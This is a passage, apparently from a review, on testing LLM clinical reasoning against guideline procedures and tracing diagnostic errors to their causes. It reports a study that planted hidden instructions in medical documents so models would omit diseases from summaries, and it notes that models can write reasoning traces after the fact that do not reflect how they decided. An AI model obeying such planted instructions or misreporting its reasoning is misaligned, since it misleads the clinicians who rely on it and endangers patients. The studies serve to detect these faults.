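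Software can write the correct steps without a model's help when a guideline consists of arithmetic. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, did this for three sets of rules used in intensive care. One of them, SOFA, gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points for how badly it is failing and adds up the points. The team filled in the rules with measurements from real patients, then checked models' reasoning against the results in two ways.

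One check tests whether a step follows from the model's previous step, and another tests whether its value is right for the patient. Suppose a model misreads a platelet count of 90 as 190 and gives no points for clotting. That score follows from the misread count, since 190 is normal, but it is wrong for the patient, who should have received two points. A third check gives the model the correct reasoning up to a certain point, so earlier mistakes cannot affect the next step.

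The two main checks gave very different results. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters, given the rules and one worked example in its prompt, derived the SOFA total correctly from its own organ scores in 89% of cases, but the total was right for the patient in only 24%. The figures were 80% and 44% for Qwen3.6-27B, and 100% and 98% for a much smaller Llama model that the team had trained on 15,000 examples. These are structured scores with exact thresholds, so the results may not apply to guidelines that depend on symptoms or judgment.

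Staniek and colleagues note that even a correct chain of steps does not prove that the model used it to reach the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about checklists and concludes that measuring faithfulness requires an intervention, such as removing a step. Comparing steps is still a good way to find faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. In the MedGuideX test, the model chose the right action in 68.3% of cases, but two judge models accepted its written path in only about 59% and 60% of cases.

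### Whether an expected answer influenced the findings

Even when a rule engine draws the conclusion, a language model usually supplies the findings. Suppose a patient's notes say that his trousers have been looser since he took up running. The model might record this as weight loss if its leading diagnosis is already cancer, but might not if it is a pulled muscle. The rule engine would process either answer correctly, and its trace would look equally sound in both cases.

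The hint experiments by Afolabi and colleagues come close to testing this. Without hints, the three models they tested answered 86% to 92% of 100 exam questions correctly. When the prompt stated that a wrong option was correct, the models chose it in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. However, choosing an exam answer is different from reading a finding, and stating that option B is correct influences a model more strongly than a suspicion in a referral letter.

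A hospital could test whether the suspected diagnosis biases the model's reading. It would give the model the same notes twice, once with "suspected pancreatic cancer" in the referral line and once with "suspected coeliac disease", and compare the findings. Any difference in what the model records about weight or pain would be bias. Asking for each finding separately, without showing the model the suspected diagnosis or the rest of the procedure, should reduce the bias but can't remove it entirely, because doctors also write their suspicions in the notes.

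### What a model represents but does not say

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of two open models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, during clinical tasks. A second model translated this activity into plain language, and a third read the translation and the final answer separately, without access to the original input.

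The team had planted hidden instructions in some of the medical documents, for example to leave diseases out of a summary. The reader detected the manipulation far more often from the translated activity than from the answer. In one set of 50 letters, it flagged 49 from the translation and two from the answer. For another kind of manipulation, it flagged only seven of 50 from the translation, so the absence of a flag doesn't rule out manipulation.

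The translation may also include information from the translating model that the clinical model never represented. A model can also represent something without acting on it. When the team gave Gemma 20 unsafe requests, it complied with six, although signs of concern about all six had appeared in its internal activity. Similarly, finding signs of a guideline's age threshold inside a model would not prove that the threshold decided the diagnosis. A tester would still have to change the threshold and see whether the answer changed.

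## What the procedures do to diagnostic accuracy

A model can follow a procedure exactly and still diagnose less accurately than it would have without one, because the procedure may omit a criterion or no procedure may exist for the patient's disease. Researchers measure the effect by running the same model on the same cases with and without procedures. The result depends on what the model does when it has no procedures. It may answer directly, reason step by step first, receive relevant guideline passages in its prompt (retrieval), or go through extra training.

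Cao and colleagues made all of these comparisons for GuideSkill, their set of Python functions that each score one disease. They used 1,403 test cases with 448 different disease codes, from four benchmarks:

- MedCaseReasoning: 894 published case reports
- ER-Reason: 360 emergency department records
- MIMIC-CDM-FI: 94 of the Boston patients with acute abdominal pain, with all test results supplied
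- MedThink-Bench: 55 difficult exam-style questions

The four models are OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Alibaba's small Qwen3.5-9B, all from 2026, and Google's medical model MedGemma 27B, from 2025.

### Gains over prompting and retrieval

Cao and colleagues weight each benchmark equally in their averages, so one exam question counts as much as 16 case reports. The table below instead gives the share of all 1,403 cases that each method got right, calculated from their published percentages.

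| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Retrieval | Procedures from guidelines | Procedures from guidelines and cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 34.5% | 33.7% | 43.7% | 47.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9% | 32.6% | 33.5% | 40.1% | 46.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 27.5% | 28.7% | 24.2% | 33.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.7% | 28.9% | 26.1% | 33.1% | 36.4% |

Diagnostic accuracy was 3 to 9 percentage points higher with the guideline procedures than with direct answers, and 7 to 10 points higher than with retrieval. If each benchmark counts equally, the gains fall to about 2 to 7 points over direct answers and 3 to 7 over retrieval.

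Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, and retrieval made two of the models clearly worse. Retrieved passages may describe the wrong disease, and the model still has to apply them correctly. Lu and colleagues also found that retrieval hurt Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, whose score on guideline decisions fell from 83.2 to 76.0 out of 100. The best alternative for GPT-5.4 was putting three solved cases in the prompt, which brought its accuracy to 37.3%.

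GuideSkill has the model list five possible diagnoses before any procedure runs, but making the list did not improve accuracy by itself. When the models made the list and then chose from it without procedures, GPT-5.4 was right in 33.8% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 30.3%, slightly less often than when they answered directly. The gain therefore comes from how GuideSkill chooses among the listed diagnoses.

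Most of the improvement was on the case reports and the emergency records. With guideline procedures, GPT-5.4 correctly diagnosed 313 of the 894 case reports, up from 230 without them, and 191 of the 360 emergency patients, up from 152. It already diagnosed 88 of the 94 abdominal patients correctly without the procedures, so it had little room to improve, and with them it diagnosed 90.

The clearest result against the procedures comes from MedThink-Bench, where Sonnet 4.6 fell from 19 correct answers (34.55%) to 14 (25.45%) when it used them. This drop could be chance, and the other three models each gained between one and three correct answers. GPT-5.4 gained three, but it got one more right when it reasoned step by step without the procedures.

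Sonnet's accuracy may have fallen because some procedures were missing. Only about half of the 55 questions had a guideline procedure for the correct disease. Suppose the model ranks the correct disease first and a wrong one second, but only the wrong one has a procedure, and it returns "strongly suggestive". If a missing procedure counts as zero, GuideSkill's default formula gives the correct disease 0.50 and the wrong one 0.58, so the system chooses the wrong one.

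### Better diagnoses or better codes

Cao and colleagues converted every correct diagnosis into one of the three-character disease codes that GuideSkill uses, and a model had to give the same code to be marked correct. The codes do not always fit the diagnosis well. In one of their examples, a man has a painful swelling of the palate that looks like a soft-tissue tumour on biopsy. The correct answer is "Other disorders of nerve roots and plexuses", so a doctor could identify the lesion correctly and still choose another code.

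Scores on the case reports depend heavily on whether answers are marked by diagnosis code or by a second model. When it answered directly, Qwen3.5-9B got 19.7% of the case reports right in the GuideSkill tests, which used codes. It got 32.7% in *MedGuideX*, which used almost the same cases but had a second model judge whether two diagnoses meant the same thing. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scored 55.0% in *MedGuideX*, more than twice what the newer GPT-5.4 scored in the GuideSkill tests. On the emergency records, however, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher in the GuideSkill tests (39.4%) than in *MedGuideX* (25.7%), so codes do not make every test harder.

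Some of GuideSkill's gain may therefore come from choosing the right code for a disease the model had already recognised. A procedure can raise the score only for diseases it covers, which favours the codes in GuideSkill's collection. This advantage would be largest for the procedures learned from cases, because the training cases came from three of the four benchmarks and were coded in similar ways. A test in which doctors judged the diagnoses rather than the codes would show how much of the gain comes from better diagnosis.

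The published descriptions of the scoring also conflict. The main text describes an exact comparison of codes, but according to an appendix, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, decided whether the two diagnoses belonged to the same category.

### Diseases without a guideline procedure

Coverage is the share of cases whose true diagnosis has a procedure. GuideSkill's procedures, written from guidelines, covered 56.5% of the test cases, but coverage varied widely between the benchmarks.

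| Benchmark | Covered by guideline procedures | Covered after learning from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | 43.1% | 100% |
| Emergency records | 79.2% | 100% |
| Abdominal pain | 100% | 100% |
| Exam-style questions | 50.9% | 87.3% |
| All 1,403 cases | 56.5% | 99.5% |

Committees write guidelines for common and important diseases, so guideline coverage is high for emergency patients and low for case reports. Doctors tend to publish case reports because the disease is rare. The procedures learned from patient cases filled nearly all the gaps.

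The exam questions give the most realistic figure for coverage, 87.3%, because the team kept them out of the training cases. The other three benchmarks supplied both training and test cases, so the same diseases were bound to appear in both. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the system's diagnosis is correct. Sonnet 4.6 had a procedure for the correct disease in 99.5% of cases but named that disease in 46.6%.

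The new procedures helped with the diseases they were written for. For codes that had no guideline procedure before, accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.3 to 22.2 points. For codes that already had one, accuracy with the revised procedures stayed the same or rose in 11 of 16 combinations and fell by at most 3.6 points in the other five.

The procedures learned from cases are more accurate but harder for doctors to check. They cover 473 codes, and 267 of those have no guideline to check the rules against. A doctor can't tell from reading the code whether a rule reflects sound medicine or a coincidence among a few patients.

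The clinician who reviewed ten of GuideSkill's procedures also reviewed 100 of the training cases, ten per procedure, and judged whether a rule based on each case would work for other patients. The clinician considered 85% of the cases suitable. For the five procedures with no guideline behind them, only 80% were suitable, so one case in five would have produced a rule that misjudges future patients. The model is supposed to keep only criteria that recur across cases, which should remove many of the bad rules but cannot remove a bias that all the cases share. Nearly all the newly covered diseases appear in the published case reports, so their procedures describe patients whose cases were unusual enough to publish.

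A hospital could use both kinds of procedure and label each one. The doctor could then see from the trace whether a conclusion is based on a guideline or on a pattern in old cases.

### When the tree makes the decision

In GuideSkill, the model's own ranking still counts for half of the final score. CPGPrompt instead asks the model a series of yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to follow a decision tree to an action. Deng and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 323 vignettes about headache, low back pain and suspected prostate cancer, and ran each vignette five times.

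The system never missed a patient who needed a referral. All 99 back pain vignettes counted as referrals, so a program that referred everybody would have done just as well on them. For prostate cancer, 91 of the 96 vignettes counted as referrals, and the system correctly did not refer the other five. The headache vignettes are a better test, because 30 of the 128 patients did not need a referral. The system's precision of 0.82 means that it referred 21 or 22 of those 30. Its F1 score was 0.90, and a program that referred everybody would have scored 0.87.

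The system did less well at choosing the right action, such as an emergency referral or a routine one. The scores below are F1 scores, with a maximum of 1.

| What the vignette contains | Headache | Back pain | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant feature | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| One feature, with a similar one ruled out | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Several relevant features | 0.41 | 0.73 | not tested |
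| No feature that calls for action | 0.06 | not tested | 1.00 |
| All vignettes | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The differences in accuracy follow the kind of finding each guideline relies on. Many decisions about prostate cancer depend on a blood test with a numerical threshold, such as a PSA level of 20 micrograms per litre, which a model can hardly misread. Headache decisions depend on what patients say they feel. When a note included the phrase "denies neurological deficits", the system often made the cautious choice of a referral. With back pain, GPT-4o had trouble combining time limits, for example when distinguishing a first episode within 12 weeks from one that had not improved after several weeks. Headache also had 24 possible actions, compared with 7 for back pain and 11 for prostate cancer, which partly explains its low score.

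These vignettes were probably easier than real notes. A model wrote them from the trees, and for the simplest kind it was told to state the key feature as a diagnosis and leave out unrelated symptoms. An error in a tree would also have carried over into the vignettes and their answers. Above all, Deng and colleagues did not run GPT-4o without a tree, so we cannot tell from their results whether the trees helped.

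Two other teams did make that comparison, both with Qwen3.5-9B, and the trees lowered overall accuracy each time. Cao and colleagues used the original CPGPrompt software, and the share of correct answers across all 1,403 cases fell from 29.7% to 25.7%. Correct answers fell from 87 to 53 among the 94 abdominal patients, but rose from 12 to 18 on the 55 exam questions and from 176 to 184 on the 894 case reports. *MedGuideX* had the model write a small tree for each patient from three retrieved recommendations, and average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 53.3% to 40.2%. Deng's team corrected its trees by hand, but neither of these teams reports doing so. A small model with uncorrected trees is a harsh test, but a hospital that skipped expert review would also be using uncorrected trees.

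Decision trees help more when the model is given the right one. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, the newest from early 2025, on 7,747 multiple-choice questions about the next step in cancer care, drawn from 55 published decision trees. Putting the relevant tree in the prompt improved most models' scores, and Meditron-70B, a medical model from 2023, rose from 23.0% to 46.2%. The tree contains the answer, and the options are the ends of its branches, so the result shows that models can read a tree they are given. With an undiagnosed patient, someone must first work out which tree applies.

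### Training the procedures into the model

A developer can also use procedures to train a model. *MedGuideX* turned 841 American guidelines into 2,793 Python functions and ran them on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. Some questions asked how the recommendation would change if one fact about the patient were different. It then trained Qwen3.5-9B on these questions. The trained model answers without running the functions.

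The procedures raised the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.9%. The gain was largest on the case reports, from 32.7% to 41.4%, and smallest on the emergency records, from 25.7% to 28.7%. With retrieval, the same model reached 54.1%. Training it on the raw text of the guidelines reduced its accuracy to 48.5%, so the form of the material made a large difference. Li and colleagues had found earlier that training on the decision trees themselves improved most models only marginally.

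Much of the improvement seems to come from practice with guideline questions, regardless of who or what supplies the answers. When the answers came from the functions, accuracy on the case reports rose by 8.7 points. In a comparison run, GPT-5.4 read the guideline and wrote the answers instead, and accuracy rose by 6.5 points. In both runs, the model was given the function alongside each question during training, so the comparison run also made some use of the procedures.

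With the trained model, the doctor no longer has a procedure to check. The functions still exist as files, but nobody can tell which of them the model learned, or whether it used one for a particular patient. The model can write an explanation that reads like a guideline, but in the tests on new guidelines, its explanations were sound less often than its recommendations were correct.

Mistakes in a function also become harder to repair once a model has trained on its answers. When the researchers checked one function against its source, a guideline on urine infections in children, they found a misplaced exception. The guideline calls for a catheter if a clean sample cannot be caught reliably, but the function could recommend both methods at once. A programmer can fix that function in minutes, but the published results come from a model trained on the uncorrected data. Training took about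 49 hours on eight graphics processors, and the developers would have to repeat at least part of it to correct an error or adopt a new edition of a guideline.

Training can also introduce new errors. On the 4,170 test questions, the trained model corrected 325 of the original model's wrong answers but got 93 wrong that the original had answered correctly. By contrast, editing one function in an external collection leaves the others unchanged.

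In the only direct comparison, training a model on guidelines was not clearly more accurate than giving it readable procedures, which makes training harder to justify. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the guidelines they had used for GuideSkill. The trained model got 467 of the 1,403 cases right, and the original model with guideline procedures got 465. When the researchers could also use cases with known diagnoses, the best trained version got 481 right and the model with procedures got 511. They tested only this one model and did not include MedGuideX, so a better training method might change the result.

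### Several conditions and unusual patients

None of the GuideSkill results apply to patients who have more than one disease at once, such as pneumonia and worsening heart failure, because Cao and colleagues removed every case whose answer was not a single disease. Their system also names only one diagnosis. It could instead list every disease whose function returns strong support, which a doctor might find more useful, but nobody measured how good such a list would be.

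Even among single diagnoses, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes confused related conditions. With the full set of procedures, it gave 293 wrong answers in which the correct disease was among the five candidates. In about 76 of those, it confused a disease with its cause or consequence. For example, a patient may have gallstones that have led to pancreatitis. Both procedures can give a correct diagnosis, but the test accepts only one code.

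Unusual presentations are also difficult, because guideline criteria describe the typical patient and GuideSkill, when it learns from cases, drops whatever appears in only one. Its good results on case reports are encouraging because many of those patients were unusual. However, the doctors who write case reports choose the relevant facts and often include the biopsy or scan that settled the diagnosis, so they have already done much of the diagnostic work.

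Patients also describe their symptoms in their own words. *MentalBench* (2026) tests models on psychiatric diagnosis, using criteria for 23 disorders that psychiatrists had put into structured form. Models did well when the description named the symptoms clearly, and substantially worse when the same kind of evidence came as a patient's fragmented story. A patient who says that food has "lost its point" may be reporting a loss of pleasure, a loss of appetite or neither, and somebody has to decide which before a procedure can use the remark.

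### Whether stronger models still benefit

In the GuideSkill tests, the guideline procedures helped stronger models more than weaker ones. They added 9.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.1 for Sonnet 4.6, but 6.3 for MedGemma and 3.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. This suggests that the procedures do more than make up for missing knowledge, because otherwise the weakest models should have gained the most. A stronger model puts the correct disease on its list more often and probably reads the findings more accurately, which gives it better inputs for the procedures.

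Training had a similar effect on a smaller scale, adding 3.9 points to a four-billion-parameter model and 5.6 to a nine-billion-parameter one. But GPT-5 averaged 65.3% on the same benchmarks without this training, compared with 58.9% for the larger trained model. A hospital that cares only about the final diagnosis would have done better with GPT-5.

These results may not carry over to the models of late 2026. Cao and colleagues also switched off the reasoning modes of Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-9B, and a model that reasons at length might find on its own some of the errors that the procedures corrected.

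The room for improvement also shrinks as models get better. Claude Opus 5, from 2026, was right in about nine out of ten KlinikeBench cases without a written procedure, so even perfect procedures could add less than ten points there. But it skipped required actions in more than half of the cases. A procedure that lists the questions and tests a patient needs could therefore help such a model more than one that picks the disease. The accuracy tests of GuideSkill and MedGuideX did not measure this benefit, because they supplied the patient's information in advance.

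## Tracing a wrong diagnosis to its cause

Because a written procedure splits a diagnosis into stages, a doctor can look for the stage where an error began. An apparent error can have any of these causes:

- The guideline does not cover the patient, or it is outdated or wrong.
- The procedure misstates the guideline.
- The software ran the wrong procedure.
- A finding is wrong or missing.
- The model or the software carried out a step incorrectly.
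- The model overrode the procedure's result.
- The diagnosis that testers treat as correct is itself wrong.

### One patient, different faults

Each row below introduces one fault and shows how it appears in a trace for the 64-year-old man with weight loss and new diabetes. As in the earlier tests, he has none of the other six features on NICE's list, so he qualifies for a CT scan under recommendation 1.2.5 only because of the diabetes. Suppose he has pancreatic cancer, which could be missed if the scan isn't recommended.

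| Fault | Example | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline does not cover the patient | The man is 58, not 64 | Every entry is correct, but no rule applies |
| Procedure misstates the guideline | The rule leaves out new-onset diabetes | There is no line for diabetes, although recommendation 1.2.5 includes it |
| Wrong procedure | The software runs only the bowel cancer rules | The result is a stool test, and 1.2.5 does not appear |
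| Finding misread | The model relies on an old note that rules out diabetes | "Diabetes: no", with last year's date beside it |
| Finding missing | The August blood test is in another hospital's system | "Diabetes: not recorded" |
| Step carried out incorrectly | The model applies the rule and slips | All three conditions are "yes", but the result is "no recommendation" |
| Result overridden | The model attributes the weight loss to diabetes | The result is "consider CT", but the advice to the GP leaves out the scan |
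| Wrong answer key | The test's author used an age limit of 65 | Every entry is correct and the result follows, but the test counts an error |

Comparing the trace's result with the advice the GP received takes seconds and shows whether the result was overridden. Running the same findings through a rule engine also takes seconds and shows whether a step was executed badly. Checking the findings against the record takes longer. A condition missing from the rule is the hardest fault to see because the trace has no line for it, so the doctor also has to read the guideline.

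These signs are reliable only if software recorded the trace while the procedure ran, because a model can write a matching trace afterwards.

When the error is in the guideline or the answer key, the trace contains no mistake. In January 2026 NICE removed an incorrect recommendation on blood tests for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow (NICE, *Update information*, 2026). A procedure written from the earlier edition could have reproduced that recommendation exactly and linked to the matching sentence. As for answer keys, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, reviewed a widely used set of 1,048 medical calculation problems with a clinician's help and discarded 108 as faulty or obsolete.

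Experts don't always agree on where a fault lies. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), experts examined failures of systems in which several language models work together. Before they discussed them, their agreement was 0.72 out of 1 on which component was mainly responsible and 0.64 on the step where the failure began. A rule engine's trace should be easier to judge, because a doctor can compare each entry with a note or a guideline sentence.

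### Replacing one stage at a time

A hospital with many errors can find out which stage to fix first by replacing one stage's output with a verified version, rerunning the cases with everything else unchanged, and counting how many errors disappear. A clinician verifies the findings by reading the records, a specialist corrects the procedure, and a rule engine takes over the execution.

Take 100 invented errors with known causes:

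| What is wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Findings only | 40 |
| Procedure only | 20 |
| Execution only | 10 |
| Findings and procedure, and both need repair | 15 |
| Findings and procedure, but either repair is enough | 5 |
| None of these three stages | 10 |

The man's case can illustrate both kinds of double fault. If the rule leaves out diabetes and the model also overlooks his weight loss, he gets no scan until someone fixes both faults. Suppose instead that he has back pain as well as diabetes, the rule leaves out diabetes, and the model overlooks only the back pain. Then he would get the scan if someone added either diabetes to the rule or back pain to the findings.

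The number of errors that each stage seems to cause depends on the order of replacement:

| Order of replacement | Removed by correct findings | Removed by correct procedure | Removed by correct execution | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, procedure, execution | 45 | 35 | 10 | 10 |
| Procedure, findings, execution | 55 | 25 | 10 | 10 |

The findings account for 10 more errors than the procedure when they are replaced first, and 30 more when the procedure is replaced first. Both orders are valid, because 20 of the errors have two causes. Replacing each stage alone removes 45, 25 and 10 errors, a total of 80, but replacing all three together removes 90.

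*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which traces failures of AI agents, deals with this by averaging over the possible orders. The average is the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide credit among contributors. In the invented example, it assigns 50 errors to the findings, 30 to the procedure and 10 to execution. These shares divide the blame fairly, but a hospital that can make only one repair needs to know how many errors each repair would remove by itself. Correcting the findings alone would remove 45 errors, not 50.

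A stage may still be faulty even if replacing it removes no errors. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) points out that a later stage may ignore its input, which hides the benefit of repairing an earlier one. For example, if a model overrides the rule engine regardless of the engine's output, perfect findings will not change the model's diagnosis.

A simpler method is to assign each error to the first stage that fails. Wang and colleagues did this for medical calculations, checking the formula first, then the values taken from the record, the arithmetic and the final answer. The order of the checks also affects the counts. In the invented example, checking the procedure before the findings would assign all 20 double faults to the procedure, so the procedure and the findings would each have 40 errors.

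Their system, MedRaC, replaces some of the model's own work with verified parts. It looks up the formula in a library and does the arithmetic in Python. It solved 64.7% of the problems, compared with 53.1% without the Python code and 25.6% without the library. Without the library, 72% of the errors began with the formula, up from 21% with it. Errors in reading the record were harder to fix. With a small Llama model, the full system reduced arithmetic errors from 426 to 74, but errors in extracting values fell only from 301 to 237.

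### Unmet obligations in respiratory cases

In *VeriDx*, Cao and Chen (2026) replaced parts of the diagnostic process. They used 188 difficult lung disease cases from real patients and revealed each one in three stages. A model had to list possible diagnoses and order tests, update both after seeing the results, and then give a final diagnosis.

| What specialists supplied | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
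|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 38% | 29% |
| The first list of diagnoses and tests | 36% | 44% | 35% |
| Both the first and the updated lists | 88% | 84% | 79% |

These are accuracy scores without medical images. For GPT-5.5, using the specialists' first list removed 6 errors per 100 cases, and using their updated list as well removed another 52. The model seems to fail mainly at revising its diagnoses and choosing further tests, but the experiment replaced the stages in only one order. The updated list alone might have removed nearly as many errors.

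Besides correcting the model's reasoning, the specialists' lists also gave it information. A model normally gets only the results of the tests it orders, so a better test plan can produce better evidence. A specialist's updated list is also likely to include the correct disease, which is a strong hint. Another oddity in the scores is that the small, older Qwen2.5-14B reached 56% without help, nearly twice GPT-5.5's score. The scoring may reward something besides diagnostic skill, such as shorter answers.

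VeriDx also locates faults without replacing anything. Its profile for each disease lists the obligations a doctor should meet before accepting the diagnosis: findings that must be present, similar diseases to exclude, essential tests, and conditions for closing the case. A model drafted the profiles from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed them. When a model proposes a disease, VeriDx marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. For example, if a model proposes pulmonary embolism without imaging evidence, an obligation remains unresolved even if the diagnosis is correct.

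The system can then revise the list of diagnoses, the test plan or both. With images included, GPT-5.5's baseline score for the final diagnosis was 0.60 out of 1. It rose to 0.64 when VeriDx corrected only the diagnoses, 0.63 when it corrected only the tests, and 0.71 when it corrected both. Correcting both raised the score by more than the two separate gains combined, perhaps because some cases needed both corrections. However, a language model did the grading, and scores varied widely between cases.

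Replacing the model-drafted profiles, which physicians had already reviewed, with profiles written by specialists raised the final score only from 0.71 to 0.72. The wording of the reviewed drafts was therefore not the main problem.

### Removing one report from the record

A reviewer can also remove a single piece of evidence and repeat the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues built a system, Decision2Care, with this in mind. At each step, a fast model gives a probability for every option, such as a test or a disease, and fixed rules turn the probabilities into actions. A complete work-up takes about two seconds, so it is quick to repeat. The same test would work on a system that executes guideline procedures, although Decision2Care doesn't.

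Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 86.5% of the 546 emergency admissions on average. In the run the team examined in detail, it made 71 errors. Its confidence was below 0.70 in 67 of these, low enough for the system to refer the case to a doctor. The other four errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each of them, confidence rose from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85 after a single imaging report. Without that report, the system reached the recorded diagnosis in three of the four cases.

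The remaining patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and Bao and colleagues conclude that the system took the radiologist's wording as the diagnosis. The system had also not ordered tests for pancreatic enzymes, which seems to have contributed to the error. When the team added the lipase result from the patient's record, the diagnosis stayed the same but the confidence fell to 0.62, low enough that a doctor would have reviewed the case.

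In another of the four cases, the error comes at least partly from the answer key. A CT scan taken the day after a gallbladder operation showed bleeding, and Decision2Care gave bleeding in the abdomen as the diagnosis. The hospital had recorded cholecystitis, the reason for the operation. Removing the CT report made the system's diagnosis match the hospital's, but only by hiding a real complication.

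If removing a report corrects an error, that report is a clue to the cause, but leaving out that type of report altogether would be a bad repair. Across all the admissions, new evidence changed the leading diagnosis from wrong to right in about 124 cases per run and from right to wrong in only four. Removing CT reports lowered accuracy by 24.4 percentage points among the 303 patients who had one. A better repair for the pancreatitis case would be a rule to measure the enzymes before settling on cholecystitis.

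### Correct diagnoses reached by unsafe routes

A hospital that traces only wrong diagnoses will miss faults that happened not to change the outcome. Suppose the CT rule leaves out diabetes, but the model wrongly records that the man has back pain. He still gets his scan because the two faults cancel out, but the next patient with diabetes may not get one.

For this reason, checking the steps can lower a score considerably. GPT-4o's accuracy on the medical calculations fell from 62.7% to 43.6% when Wang and colleagues required every step to be correct. Part of the drop came from stricter limits on rounding.

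In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in the care of individual patients. (This is not the team behind MEGA-CDP.) They replayed 300 cases step by step: 96 heart patients from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from MIMIC-IV and 108 vignettes. Seven AI systems worked on the Chinese cases and four on the others. At each step, a system chose tests, treatments and where the patient should go next, using only the evidence available by then.

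Three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated every decision in a sample of 300 runs, and senior physicians settled the large disagreements. Many runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis had included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm:

| Cases | Share of acceptable diagnoses reached by an unsafe route |
|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% |
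| Vignettes | 39.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its runs on the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of those runs were unsafe along the way. The most common failure in these cases was leaving out an urgent action.

The exact percentages depend heavily on who judges the harm. In a separate pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors, and their agreement on whether the harm was at least moderate was only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance. The ratings also describe potential harm, since no patient received this care. The figure for MIMIC-IV may be higher partly because the data's terms of use excluded GPT-5.6 Sol.

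### From cause to repair

Each cause calls for a different repair:

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Guideline incomplete, outdated or wrong | Adopt the new edition, or tell the doctor that no reliable rule applies |
| Procedure misstates the guideline | Correct the rule and have a specialist approve it |
| Wrong procedure | Run more procedures, or change how the software selects them |
| Finding misread | Reword the question, or have ordinary code do any calculation |
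| Finding missing | Obtain the record, ask the patient or order the test |
| Step carried out incorrectly | Use a rule engine, or fix its code |
| Result overridden | Show the procedure's result beside the model's advice, with a reason for the difference |
| Wrong answer key | Correct the key and score all the systems again |

Correcting a rule can help more patients than correcting one patient's finding, because the rule applies to others too. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025) describes the Large Language Expert, a system from the American cancer care company Color Health that keeps findings separate from rules. The system turns each guideline into questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a logical formula for each recommendation. A model answers the questions from the patient's record and cites the sentences it used. If a doctor corrects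 an answer, software applies the formula to the new value.

The system recommends tests for patients who already have a cancer diagnosis, so the study does not measure diagnostic accuracy. The study covered 50 patients with breast cancer and 50 with colon cancer from the University of California, San Francisco. The system processed each patient's records twice, once as they stood at diagnosis and once just before treatment. A primary care physician employed by Color changed 260 of the system's 12,532 answers, or 2.1%. About 160 of the changes corrected real errors. Most of the others addressed problems caused by removing personal details from the records, and a few were the physician's own mistakes.

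| Cause of the real errors | Share | Example | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified inference | 40.4% | The model assumed that a patient over 50 was postmenopausal | Add the criteria for menopause to the procedure |
| Date calculation | 36.6% | The model answered that a 56-year-old was not under 65 | Have ordinary code calculate ages |
| Ambiguous question | 23.0% | A question about "advanced disease (stage III)" could also include stage IV | Reword the question |

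A single piece of code for handling dates could therefore prevent more than a third of these errors, and the same errors in future patients. Date errors also carried over into later steps, where they accounted for 47.2% of the roughly 125 real corrections the physician made to the recommended tests. In one of these, the system gave a patient's age as 62 instead of 55, but the recommendation for genetic testing was still right because it applied to anyone under 65.

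In *Expertise is what we want*, an article on Color's website, Al-Dajani (2026) argues that errors are easier to locate and correct when a model answers only narrow questions. The study supports this, but the physician was the only reviewer and may have missed errors. The repairs in the table were also only planned, and the team had not yet measured their effect.

Some corrections should not lead to a new rule. In 39.2% of the real corrections to the recommended tests, the physician used clinical judgement to depart from the procedure. For example, the system recommended a PET-CT scan because kidney failure and an enlarged heart suggested that cancer had spread to other organs. The physician removed the scan because cancer had not caused either problem. Deleting the rule would deprive other patients of a scan they need, but the question in the procedure could be reworded to "Is the organ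 damage likely to come from the cancer?"

### Testing the repair

A repair can remove the original error and still cause new ones. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 cases by returning to the system's first error and continuing from there in different ways. In one version, they told the system only that its decision was unacceptable and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

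| Outcome | Rejection only | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next step | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| New, potentially unsafe problem within two steps | 19.7% | 30.2% |

After an explained correction, only 39.6% of cases ended with the error resolved, an acceptable decision and no new unsafe problem. The corrections were rarely at fault. The researchers suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it outdated.

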